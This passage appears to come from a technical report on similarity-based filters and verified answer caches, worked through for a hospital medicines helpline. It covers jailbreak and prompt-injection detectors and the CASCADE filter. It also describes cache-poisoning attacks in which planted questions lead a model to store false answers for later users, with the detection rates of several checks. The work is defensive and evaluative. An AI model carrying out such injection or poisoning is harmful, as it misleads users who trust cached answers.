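The operator can choose among three kinds of rule. Under a count rule, the system might refuse a request if two of the five nearest documents are flagged. Under a rank rule, it might refuse if any of the top three is flagged. Under a score rule, it refuses if the request's similarity to flagged documents, or a measure of how highly those documents rank, exceeds a set value.

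Buonocore and Parimbelli tested retrieval-augmented rejection on HarmfulQA, a collection of 1,960 potentially harmful questions in 98 subtopics. An unrestricted language model wrote a flagged document for each subtopic, and the researchers added harmless documents. Retrieval-augmented rejection blocked 88.8% of the harmful questions and about 26% of the harmless questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, refused 69.4% and about 7%. Putting the filter in front of Claude stopped 90.8% of the harmful questions and 28% of the harmless ones.

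The test conditions favoured the filter, because each harmful question belonged to a subtopic for which the database already held a flagged document, and the researchers chose their cut-offs after looking at the test results. They acknowledge that the method is only as good as its list of harms. A new kind of harmful question could easily get past it, although they point out that an operator can add a flagged document as soon as someone notices such a question.

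Count and rank rules have the same weakness as the vote. A search for the five nearest documents always returns five, however distant they are, so if a question is unlike anything in the database, the answer depends on which documents happen to be least distant. Only a rule with a minimum similarity can return no match, and a filter based on forbidden examples allows any question that has no match.

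*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes T3, a detector that learns only from harmless prompts, about 40,000 in total, and flags prompts that deviate from them. For each of three embedding models, T3 computes four features that describe how a new prompt sits among its neighbours, such as whether it falls inside the neighbourhood of any harmless prompt. It then checks whether the combination of features is normal for harmless text.

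On OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive posts, T3 wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts when set to catch 95% of the offensive posts. The best competing method wrongly flagged 75.2%. However, the harmless test prompts came from the same collections as the reference prompts, while the offensive posts came from elsewhere. T3 may therefore have partly learned to distinguish instructions written for a chatbot from posts written for social media. That explanation fits less well with the 75% reduction in false refusals that the paper also reports on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal.

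A detector of unusual text is unlikely to flag the message from the patient who has taken two tablets, because it is ordinary English about an ordinary medicine. Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts have to deviate from ordinary language to work, which may be true of many attempts to trick a model but isn't true of his message. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports the opposite mistake in detectors trained only on harmless data, which tend to reject new kinds of harmless prompts as malicious. On the medicines line, the question about locking up a bicycle would be such a prompt.

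Researchers also disagree about which side is easier to describe. Ganguly and colleagues say that legitimate requests occupy a fairly concentrated region, from which attacks stand out. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that harmful queries form a tight cluster while harmless ones vary widely, so its detector stores only harmful queries. It flags a new query if the mean distance to its $K$ nearest neighbours,

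$$d(q)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert x(q)-x_j\rVert,$$

is small enough. Both claims may be correct, because the two systems represent text differently. Ganguly and colleagues use sentence embeddings, which mostly reflect what a text is about. The other detector uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to the first token of its reply (a token is a word or part of a word). Models tend to begin their refusals in similar ways, which could pull harmful queries on very different subjects together.

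These choices matter most for a request unlike anything in the store:

| Stored examples | What happens to an unfamiliar request | Likely mistake on the medicines line |
|---|---|---|
| Approved only, with a distance limit | It goes to the fallback | The cyclist gets no answer |
| Forbidden only, with a distance limit | It gets through | The unlabelled tablet gets through |
| Both, with a vote | The less distant side decides | Either mistake, more or less by chance |
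| Both, with a vote and a distance limit | It goes to the fallback | The cyclist gets no answer |

The hospital should answer medium- and high-risk requests only when they are close to an approved example, since declining to answer the cyclist's question does little harm by comparison. Forbidden examples can still help as a secondary check. If the pharmacists store a dozen ways of describing a double dose, a message such as "had my ramipril and then had it again by mistake" will probably be closer to one of those than to the missed-dose precedent. The system should use such a match only to block an answer, and should not send an answer just because a request is far from every forbidden example.

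### A vote over a model's internal states

Sentence embeddings can place a harmless request and a dangerous one close together because they use similar words. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, try to separate them by using what happens inside a language model as it reads the prompt. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the calculation in detail:

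1. The operator collects 50 prompts to allow and 50 to reject, and puts an instruction in front of each that tells the model how to sort them.
2. An ordinary language model, with its weights unchanged, reads all 100. The system saves the *hidden state* at the last token from nine evenly spaced layers. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer has computed at that point in the text.
3. The system standardises these numbers with the mean and standard deviation of the 100 examples, and scales each list to length 1.
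4. It gives each layer a weight according to how well that layer separates the allowed prompts from the rejected ones.
5. It processes a new prompt in the same way. In each layer the 13 nearest examples vote, with weights of 1 over the cosine distance, and the weighted average of the nine results is the score $s_{\text{act}}$.
6. A small sentence encoder, which produces ordinary embeddings, runs the same vote among the same 100 prompts and gives a second score, $s_{\text{emb}}$.
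7. The system combines the two scores and compares the result with a threshold.

The layer weights in step 4 come from the Fisher ratio $J_\ell=B_\ell/W_\ell$. $B_\ell$ is the squared distance between the average allowed prompt and the average rejected prompt in layer $\ell$, and $W_\ell$ measures how widely the prompts scatter around their own averages. Each layer's weight is $e^{J_\ell}$ divided by the sum of these exponentials over all nine layers. A layer with a ratio of 1 therefore counts about 1.65 times as much as one with a ratio of 0.5.

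For step 7, the system treats a score's distance from 0.5 as its confidence, $c=|s-0.5|$. If the two confidences differ by more than 0.1, the system uses only the score with the higher confidence. Otherwise it averages the two scores, weighted by confidence. Suppose $s_{\text{act}}$ is 0.30 and $s_{\text{emb}}$ is 0.65. The confidences are 0.20 and 0.15, which differ by less than 0.1, so the result is the weighted average, (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.65)/0.35 = 0.45.

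This way of combining scores makes the lack of a distance limit a more serious problem. Suppose the 13 prompts nearest to the message about the foreign tablet are all allowed but far from it. The sentence encoder's score is then 0, with the highest possible confidence, 0.5. If the score from the language model's hidden states were 0.85, a fairly strong warning, with a confidence of 0.35, the system would discard it and return a risk of 0. An operator using kNNGuard for a precedent policy should therefore check the distances before the system combines the scores.

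The security company Mindgard developed the method with Lancaster University. Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 score (the earlier F-beta score with β = 1) of 87.4% over six domains. The best fine-tuned competitor reached 82.7%, though Mindgard notes that the comparison covers somewhat different domains. kNNGuard scored 99.1% and 99.3% on two coding domains and 95.3% on medical prompts, with false-positive rates of at most 0.9%. If the average is a simple mean, the other three domains (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) averaged about 77%.

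The medical result looks encouraging for the medicines line, but the task was to keep a healthcare assistant on topic. A forgotten tablet and a double dose are both on topic, so the result doesn't show whether the system can tell them apart. The hospital would benefit more from how quickly an operator can update the system. Mindgard reports processing a bank of 100 prompts in about eight seconds and one of 13,854 prompts in just under seven minutes, while fine-tuning the same model took about seven hours. A pharmacist who discovers a dangerous new wording could add it to the examples, and it would take effect almost at once.

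### When requests get longer

Ronchetti tested whether kNNGuard still works when the prompts are much longer than the stored examples. The stored examples had at most 256 tokens, and he tested three groups of inputs: up to 256 tokens, 257 to 1,000, and more than 1,000. He measured AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Task and language model | Score used | Short | Medium | Long |
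|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, Qwen3.5-4B | Hidden states | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.587 |
| Harmful content, Qwen3.5-4B | Combined | 0.810 | 0.806 | 0.755 |
| Harmful content, Gemma-4-E4B-it | Hidden states | 0.706 | 0.628 | 0.521 |
| Harmful content, Gemma-4-E4B-it | Combined | 0.746 | 0.741 | 0.687 |
| Unsupported answers, Qwen3.5-4B | Hidden states | 0.995 | 0.725 | 0.598 |
| Unsupported answers, Gemma-4-E4B-it | Hidden states | 0.992 | 0.695 | 0.513 |

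In the unsupported-answer task, the system reads a passage, a question and an answer, and must detect whether the passage supports the answer. Long inputs reduced a nearly perfect ranking to little better than guessing.

One cause is that hidden states shift as a text gets longer, whatever it is about. In the unsupported-answers task, Ronchetti compared the average of the allowed examples in the bank with the average of the new inputs that the system should allow. With Qwen3.5-4B, the cosine between them was 0.840 for short inputs and 0.255 for long ones. The long inputs had moved away from the whole bank, so the vote among their neighbours was no longer very informative.

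The sentence encoder had a different problem. It reads only the first 256 tokens, and in the unsupported-answers task the question and answer come after the passage, so it never reached them in any of the long inputs. Even when it read the whole input, its scores stayed near chance. Embeddings record what a text is about, and in this task correct and wrong answers are about the same thing. Ronchetti also blames dilution, because one harmful sentence barely changes a single embedding that represents thousands of tokens.

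Surprisingly, the short reading window helped with harmful content. Harmful topics ran throughout the long prompts, so the first 256 tokens were usually enough to identify them, and that length matched the stored examples. With Qwen3.5-4B, the sentence encoder alone scored 0.811 on long inputs, compared with 0.755 for the combined system.

Ronchetti tried several repairs that need no training. For long inputs with harmful content, averaged over the two language models, the results were:

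| Configuration (each of the last two rows adds to the row above) | Hidden states | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Original bank of short examples | 0.554 | 0.721 |
| One bank with short and long examples | 0.672 | 0.876 |
| Separate banks, chosen by input length | 0.722 | 0.886 |
| Sentence encoder that reads the whole text | 0.722 | 0.828 |
| Scoring every 256 tokens and averaging the two riskiest scores | 0.828 | 0.853 |

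Separate banks gave the best combined score and left the results for short prompts unchanged, while the mixed bank made those results slightly worse. The encoder that reads the whole text lowered the combined score. None of the repairs made the check for unsupported answers work well on long inputs, where the best result was 0.607. The tests cover only two small language models and two data sets, so the ranking of the repairs may differ for other models and data.

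Most messages to the medicines line are short, but the check on risk level may read the whole conversation. If the hospital also used that conversation to search the store, it might compare 2,000 tokens with stored questions of 20, the mismatch that Ronchetti found. Searching with a short restatement of the patient's current question would work better.

In the audit, the mean cosine distance to the 13 nearest neighbours rose from 0.706 to 0.869 with Qwen3.5-4B as inputs grew longer. A limit between these values might have flagged many long inputs as unfamiliar, which the vote could not do. But short inputs of the expected kind already averaged 0.706, so the medicines line's limit of 0.10 for medium risk would have rejected nearly all of them. A distance limit is meaningful only for the representation on which the operator set it, so an operator who changes the embedding model needs to set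 a new limit.

### Leaving the decision to a later stage

A filter can use a similarity score as one input among several. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audit their own filter of this kind, CASCADE. It checks for prompt injection, text that tries to override a language model's instructions, in systems where the model calls outside tools.

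CASCADE compares each incoming text with 565 reference texts. Of these, 144 illustrate six kinds of intent, and the other 421 are labelled harmless (176) or malicious (245). The comparison produces a risk score between 0 and 1. A later policy stage combines this score with the findings of fixed rules, then allows the text, refers it to a person or blocks it. The medicines line could weigh similarity together with the risk level and the precedent's conditions in the same way.

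In a test with 5,000 texts and no language model to help with the review, the filter allowed 1,525, referred 3,424 (68.5%) to a person and blocked 51. The referral rate was high partly because about 70% of the texts were attacks. Of the 1,521 harmless texts, the filter referred 155, or about 10%, and blocked 23. These results may be optimistic, since many test texts consisted of another text inside a fixed wrapper, which made them easier to classify. Among distinct harmless texts without a wrapper, the filter referred or blocked 21%.

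About 73% of the distinct reference texts also appeared word for word among the 5,000 test texts. Among attacks without a wrapper, CASCADE detected 92% of those in the reference set and 83% of those that were not. This doesn't prove that the overlap caused the difference, but an operator should test a precedent store with requests that are not already in it.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also read eight harmless texts, drawn at random from those that CASCADE flagged but the rule engine alone did not. Four were ordinary, including questions about a company's customer-service number and how to repair a cracked pipe. Three of these had similarity-based risk scores of 0.51 to 0.52, and the researchers suspect that the scores reflected the form of a short question rather than its content. Patients mostly write short questions, so the hospital should check whether its own scores rise for the same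 reason.

Splitting the score from the decision also makes mistakes harder to trace. CASCADE recorded the similarity-based score but not the combined score that the policy stage used. Of 1,552 texts logged as below the referral threshold of 0.36, 1,030 had a recorded score at or above it. Some decisions also depended on when a text arrived. The filter blocked twelve malicious texts early in the run but only referred them when they came up again later, because its thresholds had changed after a warm-up period. If the medicines line combines similarity with other information, it should record for every message the nearest precedent, its distance, the combined score and the threshold in force.

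## Telling a valid match from a similar one

A similarity score compares two questions, but a match is valid only if the stored answer is correct and complete for the new question. One changed word can make the difference. The missed-dose precedent answers the question "I forgot my ramipril this morning. Should I take it now?", but only for adults who missed one dose and noticed the same day. (Ramipril is a blood pressure medicine.) Another approved answer, to "Which painkillers can I take with ramipril?", recommends paracetamol. Each message below closely resembles one of these questions, yet the stored answer is wrong for it:

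| Difference | New message | Why the stored answer doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Another drug | I forgot my methotrexate this morning. Should I take it now? | Arthritis patients take methotrexate once a week, so other rules apply |
| Another dose | I forgot my ramipril yesterday and this morning. Should I take it now? | The patient might take both tablets at once |
| A negation | Which painkillers can't I take with ramipril? | The patient would think paracetamol is one to avoid |
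| A child | My son forgot his ramipril this morning. Should he take it now? | The pharmacists approved the answer only for adults |
| Changed guidance | I forgot my ramipril this morning. Should I take it now? | The hospital changed its advice last week |

The last message repeats the stored question word for word, so its cosine is exactly 1.

Follow-up questions cause similar trouble. "What if I've already had breakfast?" could be about a forgotten tablet or a blood test. *MeanCache* (Gill, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the earlier conversation as well as the question. On follow-up questions, its precision was 32% higher than that of GPTCache, a widely used program that compares only the questions. Both are *semantic caches*, which store a language model's answers and reuse them for similar questions, mainly to save time and money. Much of the evidence on false matches comes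 from such caches. Experts usually haven't approved the stored answers, but the caches match questions in the same way as a precedent store.

### Why no threshold can separate them

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, set out the problem as a short argument. Let $k$ be a stored question, $q^+$ a new question that its answer fits and $q^-$ one that it doesn't fit. Suppose $q^-$ scores at least as high as $q^+$. Any threshold $\tau$ that admits $q^+$ then satisfies

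$$\cos(k,q^-)\ \ge\ \cos(k,q^+)\ \ge\ \tau,$$

so it admits $q^-$ as well.

Suppose the message "Missed today's ramipril, only just noticed, OK to have it late?" scores 0.91 against the missed-dose precedent, and the methotrexate message scores 0.95. A threshold of 0.90 admits both. A threshold of 0.93 rejects the valid message and admits the dangerous one, and 0.97 rejects both. Giving each precedent its own threshold, as Schroeder, Desai and colleagues do in *vCache*, can't separate this pair either, because both messages are compared with the same precedent.

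Negating one of two similar sentences can raise their cosine similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" with one saying that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated.

Part of the reason is that reversing an instruction usually takes only a word or two, while restating it faithfully may replace nearly every word. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured this by dividing the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. The result was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. Another part is that embedding models infer a word's meaning from the words around it, and opposites tend to appear in the same surroundings, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains.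 That paper improved a model's handling of negation by training it further on contrasting examples.

Frias also audited a program meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original. It raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two texts fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. The altered instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and the 15 faithful rewrites between 0.869 and 0.993, so the two groups overlapped almost completely. Changed quantities were among the hardest to detect, which is worrying for a service that answers questions about doses.

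Raising the similarity threshold can increase the share of matches that are wrong, because a higher score doesn't always mean a safer match. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *InstCache*, ran GPTCache on real chatbot questions and asked a language model whether each matched pair would have similar answers. At a threshold of 0.90, the cache found a match for 22.00% of questions, and 29.86% of those matches were wrong. At 0.95, it matched 17.68%, and 33.55% were wrong. Per 10,000 questions, the stricter threshold removed about 64 wrong matches and 368 good ones. The embedding model was small and dated, and the judging model may have been too strict in some cases.

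Better embedding models help. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best of nine configurations ranked them correctly 79 to 90% of the time. But the best threshold typically shifted by 0.26 between close and distant wording. Frias tried to correct for this by giving the program the word overlap as a second input. This version was fitted on one set of texts and tested on two others, where its balanced accuracy was 0.750 and 0.533 (guessing gives 0.5). All the sets were small and had a single annotator, so the exact figures are uncertain.

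### What an embedding discards

A more complex rule than a threshold might separate some of these pairs, but it can only use the information in the embeddings. If an embedding model places "I forgot my ramipril this morning" and "I forgot my ramipril yesterday morning" at the same point, any rule based only on embeddings must treat the two messages alike, even though the approved answer fits only one of them.

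Zhang and colleagues state this in terms of information theory. Let $Y$ be 1 if a match is valid and 0 if it isn't. $X$ stands for the full text of the stored question, the new question and the stored answer, and $Z$ for the embeddings of the two questions. $I(Y;X)$ measures how much the text reveals about validity, and $I(Y;X\mid Z)$ how much it still reveals to someone who already knows the embeddings. Then

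$$I(Y;Z)=I(Y;X)-I(Y;X\mid Z).$$

If the last term is above zero, the embeddings contain less information about validity than the text does, and no calculation on the embeddings can recover the missing information.

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise invalid matches and tested them on a kind absent from training. A classifier given the embeddings of both questions stopped 61.5% of the invalid matches, and one also given the embedding of the stored answer stopped 76.3%. Because a language model had generated each answer from the stored question without any randomness, the researchers conclude that the improvement came from information in the stored question that its embedding had lost.

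This is good evidence that a classifier has trouble finding the information in the embeddings, but weaker evidence that the information is absent. Two different short questions will rarely get exactly the same embedding, so a better classifier might find traces of the information that these simple ones missed. The distinction matters little to an operator, since the text is available anyway and is easier to work with.

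Even comparing the texts doesn't always show whether a match is valid. When the hospital changes its advice on missed doses, the stored question, the new question and the stored answer all stay the same, even though the answer is now out of date. *Many Steps into One* (2026) calls such a match stale if the answer would have been correct when the system stored it. The system can detect this only from something outside the three texts, such as an expiry date or a notice that the guidance has changed.

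### Comparing extracted fields

The most direct check on the text picks out the facts that decide whether an answer applies, and compares them with the precedent's conditions. Suppose a patient writes, "I forgot my 5 mg ramipril yesterday morning. Should I take it now?" The message is medium risk and scores 0.95 against the missed-dose precedent, well above the threshold of 0.90. The field check then gives:

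| Field | The precedent requires | The message gives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Ramipril | Ramipril | Match |
| Strength | Any | 5 mg | Match |
| Doses missed | One | One | Match |
| When noticed | The same day | The next day | Conflict |
| Patient | Adult | Not stated | Unknown |
| Guidance | Still current | Entry expires in March | Match |

The word "yesterday" blocks the match because the stored answer is to take the forgotten tablet now, which could mean taking it on top of today's. If only the patient's age had been unclear, the system could have asked for it. But the timing already conflicts, so knowing the age wouldn't change the result, and the system goes straight to the fallback.

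The comparison takes almost no time. The main burden is that the pharmacists have to write down the conditions for 400 answers, field by field, and keep a list of drug names, brand names and common misspellings.

Extraction often fails because people use unexpected words. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) describes a pattern that required "buy", "need", "purchase" or "get" before a product name, so it failed when a customer wrote "want". On the medicines line, a pattern that requires "forgot" or "missed" would fail on "my ramipril slipped my mind". These failures do little harm as long as the system treats a field it can't fill as unknown.

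A greater danger is a fact that no field covers. Someone might write, "I forgot my ramipril this morning, so I had one of my wife's blood pressure tablets. Should I take mine now?" The drug, the number of missed doses and the timing all match the precedent. Unless the pharmacists thought to add a field for other medicines taken since the missed dose, the message would pass the check.

### A verified cache for business data

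Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*, put such a check into a working system at PayPal, where analysts ask questions about business data. The researchers found four kinds of question that embeddings confuse:

- questions about a different thing, such as another region, metric or time period;
- questions with a different purpose, such as looking up a figure or comparing two;
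- questions with the opposite direction, such as growth or decline;
- questions about "current" or "latest" data for which the stored answer has expired.

The system uses the similarity score only to find candidates. It then runs a separate check for each way a similar case can be mistaken for a valid match, starting with the checks that need the least computation. It reuses the answer only if every check passes. Otherwise, it works out a new one.

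In a test of 200 questions, 54 were rewordings that should have matched a stored question, and the other 146 should not have matched any. The system recognised 47 of the 54 rewordings and made no false matches. The seven it missed had similarity scores too low to become candidates. All 146 invalid questions scored high enough to become candidates, so a cache that relied on similarity alone would have reused a wrong answer for every one of them.

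The additional checks took about 20 milliseconds. A reused answer took 408 milliseconds on average, mostly to compute the embedding, while a new answer took 3.42 seconds.

Rathore and colleagues point out that their test covers the confusions their system was designed to catch and doesn't represent ordinary traffic. They wrote 50 questions by hand and expanded them into the 200, deliberately including many that would fool an embedding. The test set included 62 questions about a different thing, 36 with a different purpose, 30 with a reversed direction and 18 edge cases, but had no category for expired answers, which are one of the four kinds of confusion.

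The sample is also small. If the 146 invalid questions were independent, zero errors would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 2%. But they came from only 38 of the handwritten questions, and zero errors in 38 independent cases would be compatible with a rate of nearly 8%. The hospital could not rely on this result for high-risk requests. Its patients also use less predictable language than business analysts, whose regions and metrics fit in a list of a few hundred terms.

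### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts together and estimates, without a list of fields, the probability that the second must be true if the first is. Two texts mean the same thing if each implies the other, so the check runs the model in both directions and uses the lower probability.

If the stored question is "I forgot my ramipril" and the new message is "I forgot my ramipril and my statin", the model might give a probability of 0.98 that the new message implies the stored question, but 0.05 for the reverse. The check uses the lower probability and rejects the match, which is correct because an answer about ramipril alone would be incomplete. But it would also reject "I forgot my 5 mg ramipril", even though the dose makes no difference to the approved answer. Requiring only that the new message imply the stored question would accept both messages. Neither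 rule separates the two cases, because the model compares meanings and has no information about which differences matter to a pharmacist.

Zhang and colleagues compared this check with others on entries that an attacker had planted in a cache. For example, a stored question asked "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?", which led the language model to store 1945 as the answer for later users. The researchers set each check so that it would reject about 5% of valid matches. The share of planted entries that each one stopped was:

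| Check | Wrong answer worked into the question | Wrong answer added after the question | Unrelated instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cosine threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% |
| Entailment in both directions | 68.5% | 67.5% | 87.8% |
| Language model as judge (DeepSeek-v4-flash) | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% |
| Smaller language model as judge (Qwen3-8B) | 41.4% | 23.7% | 100% |

Entailment did much better than a higher threshold on the two subtler attacks, which are also the ones most like the pairs on the medicines line, but it missed almost a third of these attacks. When it could reject only 1% of valid matches, it stopped 26.4% of one type and 44.4% of the other.

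Such a model is small enough to run on the hospital's own server and should add only a fraction of a second. The greater concern is that it may perform worse on new texts. In Frias's audit, an entailment model had an AUROC of 0.831 on one set of instructions but only 0.533 on a set written separately, which is close to guessing. The second set had only 40 pairs, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. Patients' questions may be harder still, because entailment models learn mostly from statements, and a question like "Should I take it now?" is neither true nor false.

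### A language model as judge

A language model can judge directly whether a match is valid. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) asks the model whether a correct and complete answer to the original question would also be correct and complete for the new one. The model must answer no if the old answer could mislead the user or omit something the new question specifically asks for. The model doesn't see the similarity score, which might otherwise influence its verdict.

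*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter list of criteria. Two questions match only if they have the same purpose, names, places, times and quantities. The judge also checks whether the answer has to be up to date or depends on the person asking. Claude Opus 4.5's verdicts matched human verdicts on 99 of 100 pairs, but with a sample of this size the true disagreement rate could still be about 5%, and the pairs were not medical.

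The DeepSeek judge in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues did less well, partly because its test consisted of deliberate attacks. It got worse when it could read the stored answer. In one collection, all ten of its votes then went against 30.1% of the valid matches, so no setting could keep false rejections to 5%. It may have started grading the answers themselves. On the medicines line, where pharmacists have already approved the answers, the hospital could tell the judge to assume that the answer is correct for the stored question and decide only whether it fits the new one.

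Delay is the main practical drawback. The DeepSeek judge took 4.4 seconds per match, longer than the PayPal system needed to work out a new answer. The Qwen3-8B judge added only 47 milliseconds on a dedicated graphics processor, but it was much less accurate.

Singh and colleagues avoid the delay by running the judge in the background. When a question scores just below the threshold, the user gets an answer by the usual route, and the judge then decides whether a vetted answer would have fitted. If so, the system stores that answer under the new wording for the next person who asks. In simulations, this increased the share of requests that received vetted answers by a factor of up to 3.9. The simulations assumed a judge that always agreed with the benchmark's labels, so the figure is an upper limit.

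The medicines line would need to use the judge at a different point. In the design by Singh and colleagues, the system sends the stored answer for any match above the threshold without a verdict from the judge, and the question about yesterday's tablet would score above it. Making users wait several seconds defeats the purpose of a cache, but a patient with a question about a missed dose can wait that long. The hospital could therefore have the judge check every medium- and high-risk match before the system sends the answer.

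The system should run the field check first, because it is less expensive and a pharmacist can see exactly why it blocked a match. The judge would then look for differences that no field covers, such as the wife's tablet, but could not overrule a conflict the field check found. Each check also rejects some valid matches. Suppose the field check wrongly rejects 5 out of 100 valid matches and the judge rejects 7.6% of the rest, the rate Zhang and colleagues measured for a single verdict on one collection. About 88 patients would then get the stored answer, and 12 would get a fallback they didn't need.

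## Setting the similarity threshold for each risk level

The checks on conditions stop many false matches, but some will still get through, and the threshold helps control how many. The hospital picked its thresholds of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97 by judgement. To set them properly, it has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than a fallback, and then measure how often matches at each score are wrong.

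### The cost rule

Suppose a fallback costs $C_f$, a wrong stored answer costs $C_w$ and a correct one costs nothing. If a precedent's answer has probability $p$ of being wrong for the new request, using it costs $pC_w$ on average. This is cheaper than the fallback if

$$pC_w<C_f,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p<\frac{C_f}{C_w}.$$

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a fallback, the system may use a precedent whose chance of being wrong is below 10%. If it is 500 times as bad, the limit is 0.2%. The pharmacists can choose the ratio by saying how many unnecessary calls they would take to prevent one wrong answer of a given kind, without having to put a price on a hospital admission.

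This is Chow's rejection rule with explicit costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives its general form. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need an exact probability. If the limit on the chance of error is 20%, an 88% and a 96% chance of being correct lead to the same decision, which is to answer.

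But a similarity score isn't a probability, so a cosine of 0.97 doesn't mean that 97% of such matches are valid. Hendrickx and colleagues also warn that Chow's rule is unsuitable when the probabilities are estimated from data. The hospital therefore has to find its thresholds by counting errors on real requests.

The cost of a fallback can change too. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (Iyengar, Kompella and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lower threshold when calling the language model would be slow or expensive, and a higher one for coding requests, where small differences in the instructions matter. The cost rule supports both adjustments. If no pharmacist is on duty on Sunday night and a fallback becomes five times as costly, the limit for high-risk requests rises from 0.2% to 1%. The paper also adjusts the threshold based on users' approval, without any guarantee on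 errors. That would be a bad idea on the medicines line, because a patient usually can't tell that a plausible answer about a missed dose is wrong.

### A test on 1,000 requests

Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 past high-risk requests and runs them through the search and the checks on conditions without sending any answers. Pharmacists then judge every match. A request counts as matched only if it also passes the checks, so the message about the double dose doesn't count, even though it scores 0.96. With the cost of one fallback as the unit, the (invented) results are:

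| Threshold | Matched | Wrong | Fallbacks | Total cost if an error costs 10 | Total cost if an error costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 700 | 42 | 300 | 720 | 21,300 |
| 0.88 | 480 | 9 | 520 | 610 | 5,020 |
| 0.94 | 250 | 0 | 750 | 750 | 750 |

If each fallback counts as 1 and each error as 10, the 300 fallbacks and 42 errors at a threshold of 0.80 total 300 + 42 × 10 = 720. Among thresholds of 0.80, 0.88 and 0.94, the total is lowest at 0.88 if an error counts as 10 and at 0.94 if it counts as 500. The hospital needs only a rough weight for errors, because 0.80 is best for weights below about 7 and 0.94 for weights above about 26, so weights of 100 and 500 lead to the same threshold.

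The cost rule's limit applies to the error rate among the matches that a lower threshold would add. Lowering the threshold from 0.88 to 0.80 adds 220 matches, of which 33 (15%) are wrong. That exceeds the 10% allowed at a ratio of 10, so 0.88 is better than 0.80 at that ratio. The average error rate can be misleading here because only 42 of all 700 matches at 0.80 (6%) are wrong, which is below the limit. Lowering the threshold from 0.94 to 0.88 adds 230 matches, of which 9 (3.9%) are wrong. That rate is acceptable at a ratio of 10 but far too high at 500.

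No errors remain in this test at a threshold of 0.94, so raising it to 0.97 can only add fallbacks. The hospital might therefore conclude that its high-risk threshold of 0.97 is too strict.

### How much an error-free test proves

That conclusion depends on how much 250 correct matches prove. If the true error rate above 0.94 is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in 250 independent matches is $(1-p)^{250}$. Setting this to 5% gives

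$$p=1-0.05^{1/250}\approx 0.012.$$

An error rate of 1.2% would still produce a clean test one time in twenty, so 1.2% is the 95% upper bound. At that rate, 250 matches would contain three wrong answers on average. At a ratio of 500, those errors would cost 1,500 and sending the other 750 requests to a pharmacist would cost 750, for a total of 2,250. Sending all 1,000 requests to a pharmacist would cost only 1,000. The clean test therefore doesn't show that the hospital should use stored answers for high-risk requests at all.

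To promise an error rate of at most 1% with the same confidence, the hospital needs $n$ error-free matches with $0.99^n\le 0.05$, which means 299. A single error raises the requirement to 473 matches. With a plausible ratio for each risk level, the numbers are:

| Risk level | Cost of an error, in fallbacks | Highest acceptable error probability | Error-free matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10% | 29 |
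| Medium | 100 | 1% | 299 |
| High | 500 | 0.2% | 1,497 |

If 5% of all requests are high risk and a quarter of those find a match, 10,000 requests yield 125 high-risk matches. Collecting 1,497 matches would take about 120,000 requests. Even then, the bound applies to the average across all matches above the threshold, and matches just above the threshold are probably worse than average.

The calculation also assumes that the hospital chose 0.94 before it saw the results. If it chose 0.94 because the errors stopped there, the bound is too optimistic. If the hospital sets the threshold just above the highest-scoring wrong match and then receives another 1,000 requests of the same kind, the highest-scoring wrong match among all 2,000 is equally likely to be in either half. The new requests therefore have a 50% chance of including at least one wrong match above the threshold, although the test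 showed none.

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on half of the requests and test it on the other half. But that would leave only about 125 matches above 0.94 for the test, which would raise the upper bound to 2.4%.

### Risk-coverage curves

A *risk-coverage curve* shows, at every threshold, the coverage and the error rate among the requests the system answered. In the hospital's test, the curve runs from 6% errors at 70% coverage to no errors at 25% coverage.

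Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, published a full set of measurements for SABER. This system decides whether a language model should answer from memory, answer from a retrieved document or say that it doesn't know. Two small predictors estimate the probability that each possible answer is correct, and SABER abstains if both estimates are below a threshold τ. Many of the test questions came with documents that contradicted what the model had learned. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, some of the results were:

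| τ | Coverage | Wrong among answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.0% | 27.1% | 38.4 |
| 0.25 | 76.0% | 22.1% | 42.4 |
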